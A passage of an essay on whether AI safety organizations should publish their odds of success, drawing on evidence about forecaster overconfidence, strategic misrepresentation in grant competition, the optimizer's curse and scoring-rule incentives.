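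The table also weakens the case for milestones as an alternative to overall odds, because anyone can calculate the overall odds by multiplying the probabilities in the column. An organization that wants to avoid publishing its overall odds would have to leave out some of the probabilities, most likely those for the later, more doubtful milestones. It could still give odds for the next two milestones, which outsiders could score by the end of 2027.

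### Easy milestones and missed goals

An organization that chooses its own milestones has a reason to choose easy ones, and funders may give it another. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that risky scientific grants were renewed at markedly lower rates than safer ones. Donors can't always tell which milestones are easy. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC moved from experiments on language models to theoretical work on simpler networks with random parameters. ARC made this change because it wants to solve the basic case first, but an organization looking for easier targets could do the same. Publishing a probability with each milestone would help, since few donors would be impressed by a target that an organization had given itself a 95% chance of meeting.

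Even a milestone that is hard to meet can be a poor choice. The standard set by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its methods with sampling, which isn't always the best alternative. ARC's overview describes an earlier experiment on small language models, in which a method inspired by ARC's theory estimated the chance of rare outputs better than simple sampling did. The method did no better than those based on red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that cause those outputs. ARC could therefore meet a milestone about sampling without giving AI companies a better tool than they already have. Red-teaming fails in some theoretical cases, and a milestone based on one of those would be more informative.

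ARPA-E had a similar gap between its research and its final goal. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) reports on a study in which Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 startups from the agency's first group of awards with 1,262 others. The agency had limited success in moving technologies towards the market, but Federal News Network, in an interview with Goldstein, described its record on patentable innovation as good. ARPA-E's managers and Goldstein agreed that the programme was working as intended, and its supporters argued that other programmes and incentives were needed to bring the inventions to market. A safety organization could also meet all its technical milestones without any AI company adopting the result.

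Milestones also don't give donors a common scale for comparing projects. The team behind the capability test in the first section would probably meet a larger share of its milestones than the team behind the deception detector, although the detector's expected benefit was much larger. A donor who funded whichever team had met the larger share would choose the capability test and get less expected benefit for the money. To compare the two, the donor still needs to know what each project would achieve if it reached its final goal, and how likely it is to do so.

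Milestones also go out of date when AI improves quickly. Winer describes ARC's work on estimators as extremely easy to divide among many people, which may make it easy to divide among AI systems too. ARC has been looking for someone to lead its automation efforts. If AI systems did much of the mathematics, ARC might meet the table's first milestone months early. Donors would then have to work out how much of the speed came from a good theory and how much from better tools.

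Faster AI progress can also lower the odds. Suppose the 10.5% chance of meeting the first four milestones already includes a 20% chance that AI makes the work obsolete before the end of 2029. If the organization raises that 20% to 40% after six months of rapid AI progress, its chance of finishing in time falls to 7.9% (10.5% × 0.6 ÷ 0.8), even if its research has gone as planned. Donors who saw only the milestones would not know that the odds had fallen.

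An organization can revise its milestones, as ARPA-E often did, but its record then becomes harder to follow. For the ARC contest, AIcrowd promised in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* to rescore every Phase 1 entry if it made major changes to the evaluation, so that old and new results would stay comparable. A safety organization could similarly report its results against both the original milestones and the new ones.

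## Whether researchers can forecast their own success

If researchers can't tell how likely their own work is to succeed, publishing their odds helps nobody, even if they give separate odds for each of five milestones. Too few AI safety agendas have finished for anyone to test directly how well researchers make these forecasts. Clinical trials are the closest comparison, because researchers register their goals and dates in advance and many later report what happened.

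### Investigators' forecasts of their own trials

From September 2013 to April 2017, Benjamin and colleagues searched a public registry every month for new trials that had not begun to recruit patients. They emailed each trial's principal investigator, the scientist in charge, and asked for three probabilities: that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main measure, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would close by the date in the registry.

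The researchers approached investigators from 4,443 trials and received 740 replies (16.7%). They could later check the main result of 104 trials, recruitment in 281 and the closing date of 536.

| | Positive result | Full recruitment | Closing on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| How often it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
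| Brier score for always saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score for always stating the historical rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Discrimination | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The discrimination figure is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect forecaster gets 1.

Investigators were overconfident about all three events. Their forecasts of positive results scored no better than always saying 50%. Yet when one trial succeeded and another failed, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability about three-quarters of the time. Investigators knew something about their trials' prospects, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Poor calibration contributed 0.064 to their Brier score of 0.25, so removing that error would have improved the score to about 0.19.

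Investigators could hardly tell which trials would run late, so the same correction would have left their forecasts of closing dates little better than the base rate. Removing the 0.406 that came from poor calibration would have lowered the score to about 0.11. Giving every trial a 13.4% chance of closing on time, the share that did, would have scored 0.12. Both corrected scores are best cases, because the same trials were used to measure the error and to remove it.

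Confident forecasts were especially unreliable. More than half of the investigators gave themselves at least a 90% chance of recruiting enough patients, but most of the trials recruited too few. The few investigators who were extremely pessimistic about recruitment or dates made better forecasts than those with moderate views.

Only one in six investigators replied, although they resembled the rest in most respects. Nobody rewarded them for accuracy, and nearly all their answers were multiples of five, so some of them may have answered in a hurry. With only 104 results, the true discrimination figure for positive results could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85.

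### Optimism in trial protocols

Researchers also make a forecast when they write a trial's protocol, because they have to state how large an effect they expect in order to work out how many patients they need. *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results* (Djulbegovic, Kumar et al., 2011) examined 359 trials by research groups sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. The effect matched the researchers' expectations in only 17% of the trials.

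*Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials* (Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues) repeated the comparison for trials from 2007 to 2017. It used the hazard ratio, which is the rate of deaths or relapses under the new treatment divided by the rate under the old one. In the median trial, the observed ratio was 1.26 times the proposed one. At that multiple, a team that expected to cut the death rate by 30% (a ratio of 0.70) would have cut it by only about 12% (a ratio of 0.88). Optimism had shrunk since earlier decades, but 77% of the protocols contained no justification for the proposed effect size.

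The effect that researchers propose for a trial isn't always the one they expect. A trial needs fewer patients to detect a larger effect, and Benjamin and colleagues point out that a team may propose a large one because it knows it can't recruit enough patients to detect a small one.

Outside review did little to correct these numbers. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, studied 50 trials that one Dutch ethics committee had approved. In 40 of them, the researchers had expected a larger effect than they found. The committee asked researchers to justify their assumptions only three times, and its review reduced the overestimate in only one trial, which contained a calculation error. A safety organization's board could easily approve an inflated 40% chance of success by checking the arithmetic without asking where the inputs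 came from.

### The inside view and the outside view

People who start businesses are even more hopeful than clinical investigators. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. On average, the owners put their own business's chances of success at 8.1 in 10, and a third of them said 10 in 10. Asked about "any business like yours", they gave an average of 5.9. Earlier studies had found that 50–71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

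Of the owners surveyed, 68% rated their own business above similar ones and only 5% rated it below. Half of all the owners had been in business for a year or more, which gave them some reason to rate themselves above a newcomer. Owners with more education, experience or capital should have had better prospects, but nine such factors together explained only about 1% of the differences in optimism. Cooper and colleagues had not yet followed the businesses to see which survived, so the survey doesn't show whether the more confident owners did better.

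The owners took what psychologists call the inside view, predicting the future of their own business from its particular plan and circumstances. A forecaster who takes the outside view picks a group of similar cases, called a reference class, and asks how often they went well. The second survey question pushed the owners towards the outside view, and their answers became more realistic. The inside view also helps explain the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take even when they know that similar tasks ran late.

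Outsiders can also neglect the outside view and overestimate someone's chances of success. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In each market, a user had asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets that other users made about outside events. Most of these people were not inflating their own prices. The gap appeared within a day of trading even in markets where the person never traded, probably because strangers could see the goal but not the person's habits. Later, the person's own trades accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the right answer.

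An outside panel could make the same mistake if it saw only a safety organization's plan. It would also need to know how similar plans had turned out, and the organization would still be the first to know when something went wrong.

Researchers may overestimate their chances even when they know the past success rate. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, how likely each paper was to be accepted. The question included the acceptance rate for the past four years, about 21%. The median answer was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8%. Even authors whom the organizers trusted to review other papers had a Brier score of about 0.36 (lower is better), while answering 25% every time would have scored 0.19. The researchers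 promised that no reviewer would see the answers, so authors had little reason to exaggerate on purpose. Readers of such forecasts will usually have to adjust for overconfidence themselves.

### How far to move from 40%

Suppose the organization building the deception detector says it has a 40% chance of success. A donor finds 20 earlier cases in which a safety organization said about 40%, and only three (15%) succeeded. The donor should start at 15%, because the leaders in those cases were just as confident as this organization's leaders. By the method Prieto used for Open Philanthropy's forecasts, three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 33%. Even this small sample casts doubt on the 40% forecast, which is above that range.

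A donor is more likely to know only that 15% of similar agendas succeeded, whatever their leaders had forecast. In that case, the leader's 40% forecast is new evidence. Its strength depends on how many times as often leaders of successful agendas forecast 40% as leaders of failed ones do. The donor multiplies the starting odds of 15 to 85 by that ratio.

| How often leaders of successful agendas say 40%, relative to leaders of failed ones | Donor's new estimate |
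|---|---|
| Equally often | 15% |
| 1.5 times as often | 21% |
| Twice as often | 26% |
| 3.8 times as often | 40% |

To accept the organization's figure, the donor would have to believe that successful leaders are almost four times as likely to give it as unsuccessful ones. That is a strong assumption, because leaders, like the entrepreneurs, may be equally confident whether or not they are well prepared.

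A test result can change the donor's estimate more. If successful agendas pass a test 80% of the time and failing ones 30%, as in the earlier stopping-rule example, a pass raises the donor's estimate from 15% to 32%. The donor can also check the result, whereas the organization's 40% forecast may partly reflect its need for money.

### Choosing a reference class for a safety agenda

The 15% is harder to find than to use. Even for clinical trials, which have thousands of records, the figure depends on which trials someone counts. The treatment showed a significant benefit in 22% of the trials that Zakeri and colleagues examined, 43% of the trials with results in the investigators' survey, and half of the Dutch trials.

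The measured share of trials that close on time also depends on how they are counted. It was 13% in the investigators' survey, but the historical rate that Benjamin and colleagues took from the same registry was 27%. One likely reason is that the historical rate left out trials that were still open, many of them presumably late, whereas the survey counted a trial as late if it was still open after its planned date.

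Goals also differ in difficulty. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI research agents propose small experiments and state in advance what result would count as a success. Four proposals tested the same idea, that a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth required 8 points and failed, though reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. A list of safety projects that "met their goals" could similarly mix strict and lenient goals.

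Earlier safety agendas are the most similar class, but there are few of them and their outcomes are hard to classify. MIRI's leaders said its private research push had failed. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its staff before it could finish, and Wentworth changed his goal partway through. If a donor counted six earlier agendas and no successes, Prieto's method would give a range for the chance of success from under 1% to about 35%. People who give ARC a 10% chance and people who give it a 1% chance could both cite that record.

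A larger reference class may fit one part of an agenda. Christiano's bet that a network's behaviour has an explanation rests on mathematicians' record of eventually explaining surprising patterns. That record is good evidence if trained networks resemble the cases mathematicians have studied, but it is little use for estimating whether the work will meet its deadline, because an explanation can take a very long time to find. New nonprofits are a better class for estimating whether an organization will keep its staff and funding, and earlier safety tools are a better class for estimating whether AI companies will adopt a new one. Using a separate class for each step takes more work, but a donor doesn't have to find a past project that resembles ARC in every way.

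### Forecasting how much time is left

Most safety agendas have to succeed before AI becomes too powerful, so estimating their odds requires forecasting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

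Progress in mathematics was the biggest surprise. Todd had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, and a success gives that forecast a squared gap of 0.86.

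Todd partly blames the choice of trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. The outside view can therefore mislead forecasters in a field that changes this quickly, because they can choose a reference class that has just gone out of date.

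Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario. By July 2026 they had raised that figure to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. But an organization would have made a much larger mistake by trusting the 2054 estimate than by trusting the scenario.

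A safety organization can misjudge both how fast its research will go and how fast AI will advance. If an organization expects to finish its research in three years and AI to overtake it in five, it expects to have two years to spare. But if the research takes 50% longer and AI overtakes it a third sooner, it will need 4.5 years and have only about 3.3. Faster AI progress could also speed up the research, so it could either raise or lower the odds of success.

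### Ranking, levels or neither

Even if an organization's odds are all too high, their order could still help a donor choose between its projects. In 2023, 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions to ICML, another large machine-learning conference, before any reviews came in. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) compares those rankings with the papers' citations over 16 months. The papers that authors ranked first got about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. The rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Rankings also leave less room for exaggeration than odds do, since an author can't put every paper first.

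Citations measure attention, though, and authors may promote their favourite papers more. Authors did less well in the NeurIPS survey. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed almost as often, so part of the problem may be that researchers don't agree on what makes a paper good.

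These authors were also ranking finished papers, while a donor usually has to choose before the work is done. Kanke found little evidence that AI agents could rank their own experiments well at that stage. The experiments they ranked highest were not measurably better than the ones they had written down first. Human experts struggle with early predictions too. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts and a specially trained AI system predicted which of two research ideas would perform better. The system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and beat the experts by a large margin.

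Experts may be better at recognizing which questions they can answer. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted the results of natural science experiments. They were right about 80% of the time when they thought the outcome followed from established principles, but only about 5% of the time when they thought someone would have to run the experiment to find out. A safety organization could likewise mark which of its milestone odds are based on something it understands well and which are guesses.

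Donors therefore have good reason to ask an organization to rank its own projects, particularly once each has produced some results. Comparing different organizations' stated probabilities is riskier, because a cautious leader's 20% may reflect a better agenda than an enthusiast's 50%. Such comparisons still have some value. Each clinical investigator forecast only one trial, yet their forecasts of positive results separated successes from failures fairly well. For completion dates, neither the stated probabilities nor their ranking was much use, and donors would do better to look up how late similar projects have been.

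Low odds may be more reliable than high ones. Rastogi and colleagues found that predictions of up to 35% roughly matched how often NeurIPS accepted the papers, while higher predictions were unrelated to the outcome. Christiano's 10% is in the more reliable range. But NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and ambitious safety agendas may succeed far less often. If only one in a hundred succeeds, a leader who says 10% is likely to be much too hopeful.

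## Whether stated odds survive the competition for money

The clinical investigators and conference authors were too hopeful on average, even though they had little to gain by exaggerating. An organization that needs a grant has a lot to gain, so even a leader who knows the true odds may give donors a higher number.

### Adding a grant to the Brier score

The Brier score rewards honesty when the forecaster cares about nothing else. Suppose a leader believes the odds of success are p and states q. The penalty will be (1 − q)² if the agenda succeeds and q² if it fails, so the expected penalty is

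p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The leader can't change the second term by stating a different number. The first term is smallest when q = p, so the leader does best by telling the truth.

Now suppose each unit of stated probability also brings the leader a benefit k, because a higher number attracts more money. Let w be the weight of the penalty, or how much the leader minds a bad score. The leader's expected payoff is

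kq − w(q − p)² − wp(1 − p).

As q rises, the benefit grows at the constant rate k and the expected penalty grows at the rate 2w(q − p). Exaggerating pays until the two rates are equal:

k = 2w(q − p), which gives q = p + k/(2w).

If the formula gives more than 1, the best report is 100%.

For example, if the true odds are 10% and k/(2w) is 0.15, the leader does best by stating 25%. In this model, the leader always gains by exaggerating a little, because the penalty for a small lie is tiny. Stating 11% instead of 10% adds 0.0001w to the expected penalty and brings a benefit of 0.003w, which is 30 times as much.

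Organizations differ in how badly they need money and how much they mind a bad score, so they may inflate their odds by different amounts. A donor who knew that every applicant added 15 points could subtract them, but uneven inflation can change which applicant looks best. If a well-funded organization with true odds of 20% adds 2 points and a desperate one with true odds of 10% adds 15, the donor will see 22% and 25% and choose the one less likely to succeed.

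The formula also assumes that someone will eventually score the forecast. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the expected penalty halves and the exaggeration doubles.

| Chance that someone scores the forecast | Best report when the true odds are 10% |
|---|---|
| Certain | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 40% |
| 1 in 4 | 70% |
| 1 in 6 or less | 100% |

The chance of a penalty for overstating a safety agenda's overall odds may be very low, because the deadline can be ten years away, and by then the leader may have left or the organization may have closed. The incentive to overstate is even stronger if organizations that fail tend to disappear before anyone scores them, since a leader who will be scored only after a success gets the best score by saying 100%, even with no grant at stake.

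Few real leaders would go that far, partly because most people dislike lying. In the formula, that dislike is like an extra penalty that applies whether or not anyone checks. Donors might also stop believing very high numbers, which would make k smaller. Christiano published his 10% in an announcement that advertised jobs, so he either valued honesty a lot or expected his readers to value it.

### Disappointment without dishonesty

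Suppose ten organizations each have a 10% chance of success and report their estimates honestly, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The estimates will average about 10%, but the highest will average about 18%, so a donor who funds the organization with the highest number will expect almost twice the true chance of success. With 50 organizations, the highest number would average about 21%.

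*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. When people choose the option with the highest estimate, they tend to choose one that was overestimated. The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one can then win without being overestimated. It doesn't disappear quickly, though. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reported that the original simulation had understated how far the chosen option falls short of its estimate. Applying the corrected figures to three agendas with true odds of 5%, 10% and 15%, and the same 5-point error, a donor would pick the best agenda 73% of the time and still overestimate the chosen agenda's odds by 2.7 points on average.

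Donors can't easily tell honest error from lying. If the errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the ten honest estimates would average about 25%, the same figure the exaggerating leader stated.

### Changing the question instead of the number

An organization can also state higher odds by choosing an easier definition of success. Suppose the detector organization has a 40% chance of building a tool that catches nine in ten planted deceptions. If it defines success as catching half of them, it might honestly say 80%.

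The Brier score encourages organizations to make their projects more likely to succeed but less useful. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a 40% chance, 0.16 for an 80% chance and about 0.05 for a 95% chance. An organization that changed its project in this way would appear to have both better odds and a better forecasting record.

A later deadline has a similar effect. If the organization moves its deadline from 2029 to 2039, it can truthfully state a higher chance of reaching its goal, even though its chance of doing so before AI becomes too powerful hasn't changed. People also have to wait longer to score the forecast.

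Sometimes an organization gains by understating its odds, which is known as sandbagging. Once it has a grant, its next grant may depend on doing better than expected. If its chance of meeting a milestone is 60% and it says 40%, a success will look more impressive and a failure will be easier to forgive. In the formula, k is now negative. The same organization could exaggerate its odds in its application and then lower them in the first progress report, which outsiders might mistake for caution.

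### Railways that looked good on paper

Nobody has shown that safety organizations distort their odds to win grants, and this would be hard to check because so few have published any odds. The best evidence comes from large public building projects, whose promoters also use forecasts to compete for money.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. Rail projects had the largest average overrun, at 45%. Cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. Rail promoters also overestimated demand. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) found that 25 rail projects carried about half as many passengers as forecast.

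Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes would be too high in some forecasts and too low in others, and would become smaller with experience. He also doubted that a whole profession could stay too optimistic for decades without noticing. The remaining explanation was what he called strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate distortion of a forecast to get a project approved.

Interviews support this explanation. Flyvbjerg quotes the American planning researcher Martin Wachs, who spoke to a young planner about a proposed light-rail extension. She had estimated two to three thousand passengers a day. An elected official told her to forecast twelve to fifteen thousand, which he thought the project needed to win a federal grant. When she refused, he asked her superior to have someone else revise the forecast. British planners described similar pressure. Flyvbjerg calls the result "survival of the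 unfittest", because the projects with the most distorted forecasts look best and win the money.

Competition may make the distortion worse. Most US highway money reaches the states through a formula, while rail projects more often have to compete with other projects for approval or win a public vote. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that this might explain why road costs exceeded their estimates by 20%, less than half the figure for rail. Rail costs may also be harder to estimate.

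The overruns alone don't prove that anyone lied. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that honest forecasts can produce the same pattern through the optimizer's curse. A government that chooses projects that look cheap will choose many whose costs were accidentally underestimated, and nobody will learn the true cost of the projects it rejected. Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence of deception, but think the average overrun can't show how much of it occurs.

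Experts don't always learn from past mistakes either. The NeurIPS authors were overconfident even though they knew the past acceptance rate. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes how Flyvbjerg and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had attributed the overruns to optimism, came to agree that both optimism and deception matter. Optimism dominates when little is at stake, and deception becomes more important as the stakes and political pressure rise. One engineer told a consultant that his firm's estimates were always too low because "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

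Whether a funder can change its mind also matters. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Most of the cost increase came before construction, and a minority of projects with enormous increases accounted for much of it. After the final go-ahead, costs rose by only about 7% on average. Sweden rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so anyone who wants a project has a reason to give a low estimate at the start.

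A safety grant is much easier to end than a half-built railway. If a donor pays a three-year grant in yearly instalments and can stop after the first, an organization that exaggerates its forecast may get only a third of the money. With k a third as large, the leader in the earlier example would add 5 points instead of 15. But the donor has to be willing to stop, and ARPA-E's record suggests that even funders with strict milestones seldom end grants early.

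### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even an adviser who doesn't need the money may have a reason to mislead a donor. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied decision markets, in which experts predict what would happen under each option and a decision maker uses the predictions to choose. According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), they showed that an expert in this position can gain by giving a false forecast, even under a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty.

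Suppose an adviser knows that agenda A has a 50% chance of success and agenda B has a 10% chance. The donor will fund whichever agenda the adviser rates higher and will score only that forecast, because the other agenda will never be tried. If the adviser is honest, the donor funds A and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.25. If the adviser says 5% for A and 10% for B, the donor funds B and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The adviser therefore gets a better score by steering the donor to the worse agenda, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false.

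The donor can remove this incentive by choosing partly at random. For example, the donor could fund the agenda with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the agenda with the lower forecast 5% of the time, then multiply the penalty by about 1.05 in the first case and by 20 in the second. On average, each forecast then counts equally, so the adviser can't gain by changing which agenda the donor is likely to choose. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, worked out how traders could achieve the same expected payoffs by buying and selling securities. The donor sometimes has to fund the worse-looking agenda, which is expensive if the grants are large. The method also doesn't address the incentives of an applicant who simply wants the grant.

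A forecast can also affect the outcome directly. If an organization puts its odds at 20% rather than 5%, it may attract better researchers, who may make success more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if the forecast worries them, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. An organization could likewise have several honest estimates of its odds, each of which would be accurate if published.

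The Brier score doesn't reliably lead forecasters to odds that are still accurate once published. Suppose an organization that states a 10% chance of success really has a 10% chance, and that each 5-point change in the stated odds moves the real chance by 1 point in the same direction. If it states 10%, its expected penalty is 0.09. If it states 0%, its real chance falls to 8% and its expected penalty to 0.08. A leader who cared only about the score would therefore discourage donors and recruits, because a project with less support is easier to predict. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

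They also proved that, when there are only two outcomes and the forecast has a limited effect on them, some scoring rules can make the error as small as anyone likes. But these rules are impractical because the reward for accuracy has to vary so much that an expert might stand to gain millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, such as complete success, partial success and failure, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simpler class of rules that discourages manipulation in a two-outcome model with audits.

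Publishing a safety organization's odds of success can change those odds, because other people may react by giving it more or less support. The organization can avoid much of this circularity by stating what it assumes about their reactions. For example, it could estimate a 10% chance of success with $5 million a year and eight researchers, and a 4% chance with half of that. These estimates don't depend on how many donors the statement attracts, and donors can use them to see what their money would add. The organization still has a reason to exaggerate the difference between the two numbers.

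### Scoring many small forecasts

A donor can score an organization on its forecasts for the next year, such as whether it will meet a milestone or hire enough people. The organization then expects any penalty to come soon, so w is no longer close to zero.

The donor needs patience to detect exaggeration, though. If an organization gives 25% odds to projects that really have a 10% chance, about 2 in 20 will succeed instead of 5. An honest forecaster would have 2 or fewer successes in 20 about 9% of the time, but 4 or fewer in 40 less than 2% of the time.

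The donor should also help choose the questions, or the organization will pick easy ones. A good record on yearly forecasts doesn't guarantee honesty about an outcome ten years away, because a leader could be honest in the forecasts that donors check and still exaggerate the unchecked long-term one. It is safer to build the overall odds from forecasts for each step, provided someone will score at least the early ones.

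### Shrinking the estimates

The usual remedy for the optimizer's curse is to move every estimate towards a base rate. How far depends on how much the applicants really differ and how large their errors are:

adjusted estimate = base rate + s × (stated odds − base rate)

Here s is the variance of the true odds divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the base rate is 10% and the true odds and the errors each have a standard deviation of 5 points, s is one half, so the donor should read 18% as 14%. If all the agendas have the same true odds, s is zero and the donor should read every estimate as 10%.

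A similar method seems to have worked in government. The UK adjusts the budgets of transport projects according to how far similar projects overran. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that the UK beat its target for finishing projects within budget by 12%, while the US fell short of its target by 17%. The two countries differ in other ways that could explain part of the gap.

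If a donor shrinks all estimates by the same proportion, their order doesn't change, so the same organizations get the money. To choose better, the donor has to shrink less reliable estimates more. Suppose one organization states 20% and supports it with several years of scored forecasts, so the donor uses an s of 0.8. Another states 25% but has no record, so the donor uses 0.2. With a base rate of 10%, the adjusted figures are 18% and 13%, and the first organization gets the money.

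Correcting for deliberate exaggeration is harder because it can penalize honesty. If all applicants believe their odds are 10% but half of them report 25%, a donor who subtracts the average exaggeration of 7.5 points will read the honest reports as 2.5% and the exaggerated ones as 17.5%. Honest organizations would lose every time, and some would probably start exaggerating too.

### Separating the forecaster from the fundraiser

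Norway requires outside consultants to check the cost estimates of its large public projects. Odeck, Welde and Volden studied the results for roads in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (2015). They found that the consultants' estimates were more accurate than the authorities', and concluded that the checks were reducing overruns.

Welde, Odeck and Saxebol found that Norwegian roads went only negligibly over budget during construction, but that estimated costs rose by 30–50% in the earlier stage, when politicians were deciding whether to go ahead. Nobody applied the checks at that stage. A donor who asks for an outside forecast only after choosing a favourite agenda could make the same mistake of checking too late.

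It also matters who pays the forecaster. Consultants told Wachs that they had to adjust their results to suit their clients, and a project's promoter wants good news. A safety organization that hired its own panel could choose a hopeful one, so the donor should hire the panel instead. The panel could privately interview the researchers, who know about failed experiments that the fundraisers may not have heard about.

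Asking the researchers separately also gives each of them less reason to exaggerate. If a donor averages ten researchers' forecasts, each can raise the average by only a tenth as much as a single leader could. If each still faces the same penalty for inaccuracy, the exaggeration in the earlier example falls from 15 points to 1.5. This works only if the researchers don't agree on a number beforehand, which is hard to expect when their jobs depend on the grant.

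### Telling the funder in confidence

A confidential forecast can't attract small donors or recruits, or produce an embarrassing headline, so the organization has fewer reasons to distort it. But if the forecast goes to the funder who is deciding on the grant, the organization still has its main reason to distort it, which is to win the grant. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing if the organization gives different funders different numbers.

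An organization could instead give a sealed forecast to a third party, who opens it after the funder has decided. Exaggerating would then do nothing to win that grant. The funder couldn't use the forecast in that decision, but would later see how the organization forecasts when no money is at stake. If the organization's unsealed forecasts are usually 15 points higher, that would suggest it exaggerates them to win funding. The organization might anticipate this comparison and exaggerate in its sealed forecasts too, especially if it expects to apply again.

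### Drawing lots

A donor can also hold a lottery among all proposals above a minimum standard. An organization that expects to pass comfortably then gains nothing by stating higher odds. The lottery also doesn't favour agendas whose odds were overestimated by chance. With the ten equal agendas, the winner's estimate would therefore average 10% instead of 18%, and the donor would lose nothing by choosing at random.

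Organizations whose true odds fall below the donor's minimum for entry are then tempted to exaggerate. If the minimum is 10%, an organization with true odds of 6% loses only 0.0016w by saying 10%, so it will exaggerate unless the chance to enter is worth very little. The donor could decide who qualifies by using an outside panel's estimate instead of the organization's own.

When proposals differ a lot, a lottery wastes information. Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated a government choosing 100 of 461 Swedish transport projects from estimates with random errors. Choosing by the estimates greatly outperformed choosing at random, even when the errors were large. So a donor should draw lots only among proposals whose differences are smaller than the likely errors in the estimates. An occasional lottery that includes lower-rated proposals would also let the donor see how some of them turn out and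 check whether the ratings predict results.

### Whether words are any harder to game

An organization that calls its agenda "promising" can't get a bad Brier score. In the formula, only the leader's own conscience keeps w above zero. Any organization can say "promising", and the word is so vague that a donor could hardly prove it was used dishonestly.

Words like "promising" may still do less damage than false numbers, because donors hear them so often that they already discount them. An invented 25% can pass for the result of an analysis. The official who demanded a figure of twelve thousand passengers wanted a number because a federal agency would take it seriously. If nobody is going to check the forecasts, asking organizations for numbers could make their exaggerations more persuasive.

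But people can check numerical estimates against results. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could measure the bias in 258 projects because the promoters had written down their expected costs. If the promoters had only called their railways "affordable", nobody could have calculated that they cost 45% more than estimated on average, and the UK would have had no basis for its corrections.

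## Whether low odds cost morale, staff and donations

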